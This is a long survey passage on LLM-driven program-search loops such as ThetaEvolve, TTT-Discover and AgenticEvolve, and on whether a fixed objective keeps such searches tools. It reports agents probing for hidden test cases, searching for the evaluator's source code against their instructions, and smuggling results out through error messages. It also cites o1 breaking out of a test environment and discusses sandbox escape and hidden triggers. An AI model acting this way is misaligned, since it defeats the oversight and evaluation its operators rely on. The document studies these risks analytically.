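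None of these studies varies all three sources together. A suitable experiment would run a strong and a weak model, each with random and with score-based choice of parents, and each with a plain and an expert formulation. It would need many runs of every combination, at budgets from $20 to thousands of dollars, on problems where no method has reached the limit. Circle packing is a poor choice because the best searches' results differ only in the fourth decimal place, and the published answers may be in newer models' training data.

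## Search loops whose proposer learns or acts over many steps

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the proposer is a frozen model that the loop calls once for each candidate. Some newer systems train the model on the evaluator's scores during the search. Others replace the single call with an agent that edits files, runs its own tests and decides when to submit a program. Either change could move some of the loop's goal-directedness into the proposer. None of the systems below makes both changes, so one can look at their effects separately.

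### How scores become weight updates

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds training to OpenEvolve's loop. At each step, a small open model generates 16 replies for each of 32 parent programs from the database, which gives up to 512 new programs. As in OpenEvolve, the evaluator scores the new programs and the database stores them. A training algorithm then uses the same scores to update the model's weights.

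The reward for a valid program is its score, which the researchers rescale for some tasks. Other replies get a fixed penalty: −0.4 if they contain no edit, −0.3 if the edit changes nothing, −0.2 if the program crashes or times out, and −0.1 if its answer breaks the rules, for example with overlapping circles. The system also penalises copies of any program already in the database, because the model could otherwise learn to repeat the best stored program and get a high reward every time.

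The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reply only with the other replies to the same prompt. In its standard form, with the limits that Wang and colleagues chose, it maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\big)\Big],\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here Rᵢ is the reward of reply i, and R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group of 16. The ratio ρ is the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) under the new weights θ divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. Training raises the probability of replies with a positive *advantage* A and lowers that of the others. Clipping removes the incentive to change any token's probability by much more than 20 to 28% at once. Because all replies in a group start from the same parent, a strong parent gives none of them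 an advantage over the rest.

A search needs one excellent program, and its average program doesn't matter. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, therefore chose an objective that favours the best replies more strongly. Their method, TTT-Discover, maximises

$$J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{\beta(s)R(s,a)}\big]\Big]$$

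where s is the stored solution from which the model starts, a is its reply and π is the model. Suppose one version of a model always scores 5, while another scores 4 nine times out of ten and 8 the tenth time. The first has the better average, 5 against 4.4. But with β = 2, and after dividing J by β to return to the scale of the scores, the first version gets 5 and the second about 6.85.

Each reply's advantage is now w − 1, where w is the reply's e^(βR) divided by the average e^(βR). A further term penalises the model for moving far from its original weights. FunSearch used the same exponential weighting to sample programs from its database for the next prompt. Here the weighting determines how the model changes.

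A β that works for one problem can be too high or too low for another. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), TTT-Discover sets β separately for each group of replies so that the weights have a KL divergence of ln 2 from equal weights. Ignoring half of the replies and weighting the other half equally would give the same divergence.

The difference between the two objectives shows up in a made-up group of four replies to a circle-packing prompt, leaving out the penalty for moving away from the original weights:

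| Reply | Reward | Advantage, ThetaEvolve | Advantage, TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy of the parent | −0.3 | −1.07 | −0.98 |
| Overlapping circles | −0.1 | −0.91 | −0.97 |
| Valid, radii add up to 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Valid, radii add up to 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.16 | 1.67 |

GRPO rewards both valid programs about equally. TTT-Discover's objective puts most of the weight on the better one.

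TTT-Discover also chooses its starting solutions differently. It gives each stored solution s the value

$$Q(s)+c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

and picks those with the highest. Q is the best reward that any reply starting from s has reached, P favours solutions that rank highly themselves, n counts how often the search has built on s or its descendants, and T is the total number of such attempts. A mediocre solution can therefore get a turn if the search has neglected it. A run trains OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps of 512 replies and costs about $500.

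### What training adds to the search

Wang and colleagues ran their loop with and without training, three times each, on models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average of the best scores:

| Task and model | Better if | Trained | Untrained, same number of steps | Untrained, more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles, 1.5B | higher | 2.350 | 2.027 | 2.099 |
| 26 circles, 8B | higher | 2.63598 | 2.63542 | 2.63595 |
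| Third autocorrelation inequality, 1.5B | lower | 1.641 | 1.683 | 1.677 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality, 8B | lower | 1.521 | 1.550 | 1.549 |
| Matrix with a large determinant, 1.5B | higher | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0.492 |
| Matrix with a large determinant, 8B | higher | 0.570 | 0.550 | 0.552 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, 8B | higher | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.942 |

In the last column, the untrained 1.5B model runs for three times as many steps and the 8B model for about one and a half times as many. Training improved results in every comparison with equal steps, and the trained models also beat the longer searches in all but one case. The exception was the determinant task, where the untrained 1.5B model, with three times as many steps, did better on average than the trained one. The gain from training was large where the untrained model was far from the record and tiny where it was already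 close. Each figure comes from three runs, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

The database was still necessary when the model was trained. When Wang and colleagues trained the model but always started it from the initial program, the results were worse than with the full loop and no training. They explain that the model almost never writes an advanced program in one step, so it gets no good examples to learn from. The stored programs provide starting points near the limit of what it can already do.

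Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with OpenEvolve and with independent sampling. All three used the same model and 25,600 samples:

| Problem | Better if | Independent samples | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 | 0.380924 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 | 1.50314 |
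| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 | 0.9610 |
| Running time of a GPU kernel, µs | lower | 5,390 | – | 1,161 | 1,371 |

These differences don't isolate the effect of training, because independent sampling also lacks the reuse of earlier solutions. OpenEvolve does reuse them, but its prompts were so long that many of the model's answers ran out of room before they were complete. On the minimum overlap problem, independent sampling alone beat AlphaEvolve's result, so some of the success there comes from the strength of the model. ThetaEvolve's comparison is better evidence that training itself helps.

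More training can also make a model worse. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that one or two training steps were best on its programming tasks. At one learning rate, performance peaked at 55% after the first step and then fell. That study used only 320 samples, ordinary GRPO and no stored solutions. It also aimed to solve many tasks on a limited budget, whereas in TTT-Discover the model can become narrow as long as it finds one record-setting solution.

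### Rewards without training

Some searches described as using a "reward" don't train the model. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve with frozen models from Google and Anthropic. They wanted to fit as many ones as possible into a table of zeros and ones, so that no three rows and three columns cross only at ones. For 11 rows and 21 columns, the search found a table with 116 ones, which is the maximum because mathematicians had already proved that more is impossible.

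The study determined the exact values of three such numbers and gave lower bounds for 41 more. It also tried seven cases with known answers and matched the answers in four. Each case cost about $15 to $30.

"Reinforced" refers to the scoring. Each program produces two tables. The first earns one point for each 1 it contains. This score is doubled if it equals the best of the run so far and quadrupled if it beats it. The second table may break the rule and earns up to half a point for breaking it less often than a random table would. If the record is 115, the first program to reach 116 gets at least 464 points, while the next gets only about half as many for the same table. A program's score thus depends on when the search finds it, although the scoring rule is fixed.

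The models themselves learned nothing. Two of the seven programs that reached a known optimum do little more than print a finished table, so they don't contain much of a method either.

### What the trained weights hold

At least some of ThetaEvolve's gains remain without its database. Wang and colleagues ran a new search with the frozen weights of the 1.5B model, taken after 150 steps of their best circle-packing run. This search improved faster and reached a better score than one with the original model, though its score was not quite as good as the full training run's. AlphaEvolve can also carry advice between rounds by evolving its prompts, but a user can read and delete that advice, whereas what ThetaEvolve learns is spread over many weights.

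The same frozen weights also helped on tasks the model had not trained on. Average results were clearly better than with the original model and often as good as those of runs trained on the new task. This suggests that the model had learned a skill more than an objective. Knowing which edits usually improve an optimisation program would help it with an inequality, whereas a goal of producing large circles would not.

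The skill involves more than getting the format right. When Wang and colleagues rewarded every reply that contained a proper edit, whatever its score, results on the third autocorrelation inequality were no better than without training. The evidence for transfer is still thin because it comes from one small model and from the checkpoint of its most successful run.

Changing the evaluator would show more clearly whether the model had learned a skill or an objective. Researchers could give the model trained on circle packing a task in which the radii should add up to exactly 1. If it kept proposing packings with large sums for longer than the original model did, its weights would hold some of the old objective. It would have learned something more general if it adapted faster than the original model.

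TTT-Discover trains a model for one problem and does not try to transfer what it learns to others. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the model "merely a means" to a single solution. Their best GPU kernel ran on an A100 in less than half the time of the best human one, although training had used only timings from the H100. This shows that the program works on other hardware, but it does not test whether the trained weights would help with other problems.

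### An agent that runs its own experiments

*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights frozen and changes what the model can do between evaluations. Each of three islands has an agent that keeps one conversation going for the whole search. The agent can edit its program, submit it to the evaluator and read any program in the shared archive. It can also write and run a script, up to ten times before each submission. The framework shows the agent good programs from neighbouring islands, and the agent decides whether to use them.

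When a conversation grows too long, the agent writes a summary for its successor, listing failed approaches, established facts, its current hypothesis and its next step. A plan can therefore carry over from one call to the next, which was impossible in FunSearch.

In one run, the agent based its first submission on its own experiments with the online bin packing problem from the FunSearch paper. It knew the distribution of item sizes but could not see the evaluator's test cases, so it generated 400 cases, ran best fit on them and measured where space was lost. Bins with less than 20 units free, too little for any item, accounted for 58% of the waste.

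It then tried to improve a table of scores by small adjustments. One attempt exceeded the time limit, so the agent rewrote its simulator to run faster. When the adjustments stopped helping, it changed its approach and estimated how much of a bin's free space L would still be empty at the end. Calling this estimate U(L), it placed an item of size s in the bin with the highest value of

$$U(L)-U(L-s)$$

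plus a small term to break ties. The first version did worse than the earlier table because the agent had no data for empty bins. Three experiments later it submitted a corrected version, which lowered the excess on the hidden cases from 6.55% to 5.39%.

In the example from the FunSearch section, an item of size 60 arrives when two bins have 75 and 90 units free. The agent's estimates are U(75) = 9, U(15) ≈ 11.1, U(90) = 9 and U(30) = 7. The first bin scores about −2.1 and the second scores 2, so the rule picks the second, as FunSearch's rule did. The agent first measured why best fit wastes space and based its rule on that finding, whereas FunSearch's model had no such data.

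To find out how much the experiments matter, Peng and colleagues ran the same system without them. This version, called No-analysis, kept the conversation, the archive and the editing tools. The table gives the average excess in percent on the benchmark OR1, which none of the searches had used, over five runs with each of three inexpensive models:

| Model | AgenticEvolve | No-analysis | OpenEvolve |
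|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.1 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

FunSearch's rule has an excess of 5.3% on the same data. AgenticEvolve performed best of the three systems, although it evaluated only about 90 candidates per run, like the third system, while OpenEvolve evaluated up to 180. Results were similar on a scheduling task in which jobs arrive at a workshop with ten machines.

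No-analysis and OpenEvolve did not differ significantly on the evaluator's hidden cases for either task with any model, so a long memory and a free choice of what to build on brought no measurable benefit without the experiments. AgenticEvolve, which does run experiments, cost several times as much per run as No-analysis, and Peng and colleagues did not test whether No-analysis could catch up with the same total budget. At equal cost, AgenticEvolve performed about as well as OpenEvolve when both used GLM.

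In a second set of tests, the task was to find the equation behind some data. AgenticEvolve recovered 11 of 12, apart from negligible extra terms, and No-analysis recovered six. One equation contained a wave whose frequency the evaluator's fitting method could not find. AgenticEvolve's agents scanned possible frequencies with their own scripts, and two of the three submitted the exact equation on their first try. An agent without scripts tested frequencies by submitting them to the evaluator one after another, and needed 107 submissions.

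On these tasks, 33 of AgenticEvolve's 36 islands ended early because the agent stopped using its tools. Unlike the loop in the spacing puzzle, an agent that can compare its equation with the data can notice that nothing is left to improve.

### Looking for information that was off limits

Peng and colleagues also searched the recorded code and reasoning for attempts to get hidden information. In three experiments on the heuristic tasks, agents tried to reconstruct the hidden test cases, for example by guessing the random seed. On one equation, an error message revealed where the evaluator was stored, and an agent's script searched the computer for the evaluator's source code and tried to load it. The agent had been instructed to stay within its own directory. All these attempts failed.

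Some agents without the experiment tool used error messages as a substitute. In one bin packing run, the agent first tested whether it would see the text of an error message. It then submitted a program that compared about 150 rules on its own test cases and reported the ranking in an error message. In an early equation run that the researchers later replaced, an agent found the training data in the same way, and the frequency it worked out spread to the other islands.

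Such behaviour was rare among the agents and absent from the samples of a system that makes single calls. In the final equation runs, 14 of the 3,988 submissions without the tool contained attempts to extract values from the evaluation. LLM-SR, which calls the same DeepSeek model once per candidate, produced 12,012 samples on the same problems. At the agents' rate, about 42 of them should have contained such an attempt, but the audit found none. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, the 14 cases came from only six runs and the LLM-SR records contain only the finished functions. Still, testing a channel and then using it takes at least two steps, and a model that retains nothing between calls can hardly do that on purpose.

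### A 53-hour search and teams of agents

Two studies from late 2026 gave stronger models more time to search for quantum circuits that need fewer resources. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations on qubits, the units of information in a quantum computer.

In October 2026, researchers from Anthropic, Harvard University and the company QuEra Computing gave Claude Mythos 5 eight such tasks. According to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*, Claude wrote each circuit as a Python program, and an evaluator checked it and multiplied the number of qubits by the number of gates. In seven tasks, Claude's designs needed fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive operation, than the best published ones. The reductions in the product of qubits and gates ranged from a factor of 4.1 to more than 9,100. The evaluator tested samples of inputs,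 so it did not prove that the circuits work for every input.

The eighth task concerned modular division, in which numbers wrap around. It is the most resource-intensive step in adding points on an elliptic curve. A quantum circuit can't simply erase its intermediate results, and earlier designs stored a record of every choice. Claude looked for a way to recover those choices from the remaining numbers. The Vietnamese newspaper report *Claude giúp máy tính lượng tử giảm hàng triệu cổng tính toán*, from Tuổi Trẻ, says that Claude's early rules worked for small numbers but failed for 256-bit numbers. Claude then went back to the algebra and found rules that held. It checked them with simulations and proved key statements in Lean.

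Claude's circuit for the whole addition uses 935 qubits and 4.01 million gates. One earlier design needs 838 qubits and 69.53 million gates, and another needs 1,446 qubits and 1.9 million gates. Claude's circuit offers a new tradeoff between qubits and gates, but the product of the two is about 3.7 billion, which is higher than the second design's 2.7 billion.

Claude chose the steps towards a better circuit, but the researchers occasionally prompted it to think more broadly during the 53-hour search for the division method. That search was therefore less independent than Anthropic suggested when it said that the loop ran "with no human input between rounds". The researchers also required Claude to develop several different approaches in parallel, because in early experiments it had doubted its own improvements and preferred familiar approaches. Exame's *Como o Claude encontrou um atalho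 para a computação quântica* (2026) likewise describes the researchers as setting the tasks and the conditions of the search.

A month later, Google DeepMind published *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026), which replaced sampled tests with proofs. Each task was a Lean file with gaps for the circuit, its cost and the proofs that both are correct, and teams of Gemini 4 agents had to fill the gaps. The agents could change files in their own workspace, so they could have made the task easier by weakening a theorem or adding an axiom. A separate program therefore compared every submission with the original file and accepted it only if the definitions and required theorems were unchanged.

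The teams worked independently but shared a wiki with the best verified solutions, reusable pieces of proof, and notes on promising ideas and dead ends. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports, citing DeepMind's blog, that agents from each team also met in a virtual conference every four hours. They could discuss unproved conjectures there, but these counted as results only after verification.

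The largest gain for a scientific application came in a simulation for fusion research, which follows 218 electrons and a fast-moving particle through hydrogen fuel. The agents' circuit switches to a representation of space in which two electrons with the same spin can't be in the same place, so it can ignore many impossible states that the earlier design had to allow for. This cuts the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step needs 1.42 times as many gates. The circuit also uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650. Together, these changes reduce the computing resources required by a factor of 11.8.

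For the arcsine function, the agents lowered the circuit's cost by a factor of 290, and part of that gain depended on a change the researchers made. The agents first worked with a restricted set of gates that an ordinary computer can test in seconds. The researchers then lifted the restriction and required Lean proofs, and the agents lowered the cost by another 11%. The researchers also chose how each team was organised, from a single agent to a hierarchy in which agents worked on separate parts of the circuit. The savings are relative to published designs, so they don't show how much the wiki or the conferences contributed.

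### The designs side by side

| Design | What persists between calls | Proposer's tools | Who sets subgoals | What updates the weights | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, AlphaEvolve | Stored programs and scores; in AlphaEvolve, optionally evolved prompts | None | Nobody across calls | Nothing | Scoring rule, weights |
| Zarankiewicz study | Stored programs, best result so far | None | People, in choosing the phases of the search | Nothing | Scoring rule, weights |
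| ThetaEvolve | Stored programs, changed weights | None | Nobody across calls | GRPO, from scores and penalties | Scoring rule, penalties |
| TTT-Discover | Stored solutions, changed weights | None | Nobody across calls | An objective that favours the best replies | Scoring rule, training objective |
| AgenticEvolve | Conversation or its summary, draft program, archive | Editing, experiments, archive, submission | The agent | Nothing | Evaluator, hidden cases, weights |
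| Claude's circuit search | Earlier designs and test results | Python, simulations, Lean | Claude, with occasional prompts from people | No training reported | Task description, evaluator |
| Gemini agent teams | Wiki, team files | Lean, simulations, numerical optimisation | Agents, within teams that people design | No training reported | Lean specification, verifier |

All of these designs have a fixed objective, but they differ in how much of the route to a high score the proposer chooses.

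### Which change adds more

Hiding the scores from the proposer would matter less in ThetaEvolve than in AgenticEvolve, because ThetaEvolve's selection rule and training algorithm would still receive them. In AgenticEvolve, selection in the strict sense has moved from the loop's code to the agent, which decides which program to build on. Without scores, the system would still keep its best programs, but the agent would lose much of its preference for building on them unless it could estimate their quality in its own experiments.

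For that reason, acting over many steps adds more to the proposer's goal-directedness than learning does under most of the accounts discussed earlier. If we assume the agent is trying to raise the score, we can better predict that it will look for the cause of the waste, repair a slow simulator and search for another channel when a tool is missing. Its choice of the next experiment is control in Demski's sense, because it can run only ten experiments before each submission. The agent also meets part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser in a way that people can inspect, since it wrote down an objective, the waste on its own test cases, and its script searched for values that lowered that waste.

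Letting the proposer learn changes the case for goal-directedness less than letting it act over many steps. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the training process is what adapts, and the model's weights stop adapting when training ends. Training should also make the model's edits easier to predict from the score, which would raise its value on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, but a habit of making good edits would do the same. Training during the search could also turn the proposer into a mesa-optimiser, an effect that may be more important but that nobody can detect from the scores.

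Someone who doubts that the agents have goals can point to their instructions. AgenticEvolve's prompt tells the agent to form a hypothesis, change the program, submit it and use the result to choose the next idea. An agent that follows this routine may be carrying out a recipe that people wrote, and its model had probably learned similar routines in earlier training. It is harder to explain in this way why agents without the tool used error messages to report results, because the prompt didn't suggest doing that. But this happened in only two of the 30 heuristic runs without the tool.

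None of these studies was designed to measure goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues' method would suit AgenticEvolve well. Researchers could test how accurately a model estimates a packing rule's waste as a separate task, then check whether it takes as much care when the estimate is one step in a long search. They could also describe one distribution of item sizes to the agent while the evaluator used another. An agent that merely followed the routine might miss the mismatch, which it would notice if it compared its own results with the official scores.

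To compare learning and acting directly, a study would have to test the same model on the same task with neither change, with each alone and with both. Peng and colleagues tested only small, inexpensive models and don't know whether experiments help stronger ones as much. The two quantum studies used much stronger models, but their main results compare the new circuits with older ones, so they give little evidence of how the same model would have done with one call per candidate.

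## Whether a fixed, checkable objective keeps the search a tool

Some proposers now learn during the search or run their own experiments, but every search loop described so far works towards a scoring rule that people wrote. One can argue that this makes the loop a tool, more like a calculator than like an employee with plans of their own. The argument has four premises:

1. People set the objective, and the search cannot change it.
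2. The objective concerns only what happens inside the evaluator.
3. No component plans beyond the next candidate.
4. People can inspect and test the result before they use it.

If all four are true, people get research results without the risks of an agent that has goals of its own. Such an agent might deceive its operators, gather resources or resist being switched off, because these steps help with almost any goal.

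### Tools, agents and strong searches

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the general case for *tool AI* in 2012, using the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. In a passage quoted in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he described two kinds of program that calculate which action would maximise some quantity. A tool summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to describe the tool as wanting something. By his definition, a search loop is a tool, because it returns a program with a score and leaves people to decide whether to run it.

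The gap between a tool and an agent can be small. A contributor to the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* points out that a tool becomes an agent if you replace "display the plan" with "execute the plan". For Google's scheduling rule, the gap was some tests and the engineers' decision to deploy it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, preferred to call such tools planning oracles, because they answer questions and their answers are plans.

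The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a powerful enough search can be dangerous without wanting anything. He described software that searches until it finds a solution that meets a formal criterion of success. That solution might be one that nobody intended, and a user who follows a harmful plan does the same damage as an agent would. If the search became sophisticated enough to plan its own work, Bostrom wrote, it could produce a plan that starts by acquiring more computing power and removing people who might interrupt it.

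### Who controls the scoring rule

A fixed objective does not by itself make a system safe. The standard example of a dangerous agent, a machine that turns everything into paper clips, also has a fixed objective, and it is dangerous because it would defend that objective against anyone who tried to change it. The search loop differs because people can replace the evaluator between runs, and nothing in the loop acts to restore the old one. The first premise is therefore reassuring only if it means that people keep control of the evaluator.

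That control depends on engineering. OpenEvolve does not enforce its markers, so an edit can change a rule that is meant to be fixed. The Lean tasks that Google DeepMind gave to its Gemini agents were better protected, because a separate program compared every submission with the original file.

Even a well-protected scoring rule applies only to the candidate programs. It doesn't determine what the proposer aims at, if anything, because the model's weights come from earlier training with other objectives. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven and more like agents. It cites a case where OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to repair broken tests. A proposer with its own aims could pursue them in the programs it writes,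 as long as their scores didn't drop.

How much a language model's aim could affect the programs depends on the system's design. Such an aim could hardly have affected FunSearch's short functions, but it could have more effect in AlphaEvolve, where the models can change hundreds of lines.

### Where the evaluator ends

The second premise is about what the objective refers to. The score in the spacing puzzle depends only on a list of numbers, so no event outside the computer can raise it. But an evaluator is also a physical process on a machine, and a search can exploit that.

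Bostrom describes an experiment in which a search for electronic circuits had to evolve an oscillator, a circuit with a regularly repeating signal, without a capacitor, which seemed indispensable. The search found a circuit that oscillated, although the researchers at first thought it shouldn't work. The circuit was using the tracks on its board as an aerial to pick up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which it then amplified. The objective concerned only the circuit's output, so a solution that relied on those computers could satisfy it.

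Program search similarly creates an incentive to use more resources. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, a candidate might have 1,000 seconds to find the best object it can. A candidate that started extra processes on the same machine could examine more objects in that time and would probably score higher. If it could reach other machines, it would do better still. Selection would keep such programs and build on them, and the population would come to consist of programs that acquire computing power, even if no part of the system understood why this helps.

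A sandbox that limits processors, memory and network access prevents this, and most of the loops described here have one. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a more general remedy, which is to include the resources a system uses in its score. Drexler argues that stronger optimisation for a bounded task tightens the limits on what a system does, because any effort spent on something else, such as planning for world domination, lowers the score. Many people, in his view, imagine that it loosens those limits.

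The argument that a system is safe because it knows only about its task works well for evolved programs. A rule that must assign jobs quickly has no room for calculations about anything else. The argument works less well for the proposer, a general-purpose language model trained on an enormous range of text before the search began. The search doesn't remove the model's knowledge of computers, companies and people. Drexler replies that a bounded task doesn't require bounded knowledge, and that translation, for example, benefits from broad knowledge of the world. But safety then depends on limiting what the system is asked and able to do, rather than on its ignorance.

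Whether a system remains a tool also depends on how people use its results. Gwern points out that Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that the traffic changes, which then affects the next routes. The feedback also reaches Google, which has a financial interest in how much people use the service. Gwern therefore suggests that Google Maps may be a "secret agent". AlphaEvolve's candidate scheduling rules were scored on recordings of past workloads, so they could not influence the data. If Google tested candidates on live workloads, engineers and customers would react to them, and programs could earn higher scores by changing those people's behaviour, even if the scoring formula stayed the same.

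### Why searches acquire planners

The third premise was true of FunSearch and is false of AgenticEvolve, whose agents carry a plan from one submission to the next. Gwern's essay explains why one should expect this change. A system that can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and what to try next will usually learn more from the same resources than one that can't. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent with enough experience can at least match a tool, because it can always choose to do nothing except answer questions.

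Evidence from program search partly supports Gwern's argument. Running experiments helped AgenticEvolve's agents find better packing rules, but each run also used more resources, which the short proof does not include.

The subject of an agent's plans matters more than whether it plans. An agent that measures where the best-fit heuristic wastes space is planning several steps ahead, but only about items and bins. It would become dangerous in Bostrom's sense if its plans included the people who run the search or the machines outside its sandbox. A few of AgenticEvolve's agents took small steps in that direction when they tried to find the evaluator's source code. They failed because of the restrictions on the system, not because of a limited planning horizon.

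Drexler thinks developers can get the benefits of planning from many specialised services that people combine as needed. Such a system would produce agents among other things, but wouldn't need an agent to run it. He does not deny that dangerous agents could exist. The post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his later remark that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". It adds that anyone who can build well-behaved systems from tools can probably build badly behaved agents from them too.

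A tool can also recommend using an agent. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool for the best plan its owner can carry out with the resources available. The tool is one of the most useful of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. Program search already has a modest version of this problem, because an evolved program can call a language model, as the scaffolds in Gideoni and colleagues' experiments did. If the evaluator rewarded success on long tasks in a real computer system, the search might produce a scaffold that makes the model act as an agent, even if the proposer never planned beyond its next reply.

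### What inspection can find

People rarely have time to read everything a search produces, so they inspect and test the best programs. They often conclude more from these tests than the results support. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) says that passing a test, benchmark or proof check justifies only the claim that a program from a system like AlphaEvolve meets the stated conditions. Claims that the program explains something or works in a different setting need separate evidence.

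Random tests also miss rare faults. If a program passes 10,000 of them, its failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. A kernel that runs a billion times a day could still fail 300,000 of those times. If a program gives a wrong answer for only one 64-bit input, a million random tests have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of including that input.

Selection doesn't remove such a fault, because the program scores the same with or without it. The FunSearch rule for the OR-Library contains several if-statements with no practical effect, which shows that code can survive a search without contributing to the score. Chance is enough to explain a harmless leftover, but not a carefully placed trigger. Someone might have tampered with the model, or the model might have an aim that the score doesn't reward. A goal-directed proposer would matter most in such a case, even with a fixed and correct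 evaluator.

People can reduce the risk by choosing a form of output that leaves little room for hidden behaviour. For example, even a malicious version of Google's scheduling rule could only have wasted capacity. A formal proof covers every input, including those nobody would think to test, but only for the properties in the formal statement.

Program search has an advantage over the advisers that worry many critics of tool AI, because it normally selects programs for their score and not for how convincing they look to reviewers. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one contributor discusses a medical system that chooses its reports by their predicted effect on the patient. Such a system might frighten a patient into suicide because the disease would then be gone. The contributor expects a tool to keep the search for an answer separate from the way it presents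 the answer. In program search, this separation breaks down if reviewers' opinions affect the score. AlphaEvolve's option to have a language model grade simplicity has this effect, and so does a human reviewer who keeps rejecting programs until one looks right.

Showing people the options before acting on them doesn't guarantee that any are good. *Tools versus agents* describes a superintelligent tool that lists ways to meet a badly worded request. One way is to cure all diseases, but the list might begin with thousands of ways to kill or lobotomise everyone, and the good solutions might not appear at all. This hardly matters with cap sets, because any valid set of 512 vectors will do. It matters more when the result is a plan for people or a complicated system, and reviewers see only a summary.

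Gwern expects human checking to weaken even where it works at first. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a computer, grandmasters originally chose most of the moves and used the program to catch mistakes. Later they mainly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who check a good system also get less practice and have less reason to look closely. A team that has approved a hundred evolved programs without finding a fault will be tempted to deploy the next one without checking it.

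In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of checker, which they call "Scientist AI". It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities. Bengio and colleagues want to train the system to explain the world rather than to act in it or please people, so that it has no goals of its own.

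A search loop differs from a Scientist AI because it keeps whatever scores best and never estimates whether the score reflects what people wanted. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. It could similarly check the best program from a search before deployment. Its estimates would have to be reliable for programs unlike any in its data, and evolutionary search is good at producing such programs.

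### Harm that needs no goals

Several risks would remain if nothing in the system had a goal:

| Risk | Does it require goal-directedness? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A proposer hides a trigger in a program | Yes, in the proposer or in a person who tampered with it | Restricted output, formal proof, independent review |
| An agent looks for ways out of its sandbox | Yes, at least for the length of the run | Isolation, monitoring |
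| A flawed program runs in critical infrastructure | No | Tests on new data, gradual deployment, a way back |
| Someone uses the search for a harmful purpose | Only in the user | Control of access, lack of a fast evaluator |
| AI development speeds up | No | Computing power, people's time, deliberate delay |

A flawed program is the most ordinary of these risks. If the items in a warehouse changed size, FunSearch's packing rule would waste space every day. The risk is greater for a large company because it runs the same program everywhere. A mistake in Google's scheduling rule would have affected all of Google's machines at once. Google could have returned to the old rule, but a power grid might fail before its operator could do the same.

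Misuse is possible because a search loop works for anyone who can write an evaluator. Bostrom made the same point about oracles, arguing that one that worked exactly as intended would still give its operator great power, which the operator might not use for the common good. Program search is less general than an oracle because it needs fast automatic scores. A virus scanner can provide them for software meant to evade it, but testing changes to an organism usually requires a laboratory. Google can monitor how its customers use AlphaEvolve, but not how people use OpenEvolve, which anyone can run with an open model.

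*LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models that plan well but have no goals may be harmless in themselves, but agents with goals that arrive later could use them straight away and become dangerous sooner. The author concludes that it might be better to slow down work on such tools and speed up work on agents, so that agents arrive before the tools become too powerful. This remedy is risky because it brings forward the systems it is meant to protect against. But the premise also applies to program search, because an agent could run AlphaEvolve as easily as a person can.

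### How much AlphaEvolve speeds up AI development

The main evidence that AlphaEvolve speeds up AI development is the kernel that shortened Gemini's training by 1%. By *Amdahl's law*, speeding up one step of a process can't save more time than the step takes. The kernel runs 23% faster, which cuts its own time by about 19%. If this saved 1% of the total, the kernel took up roughly 5% of the original training time, and even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that.

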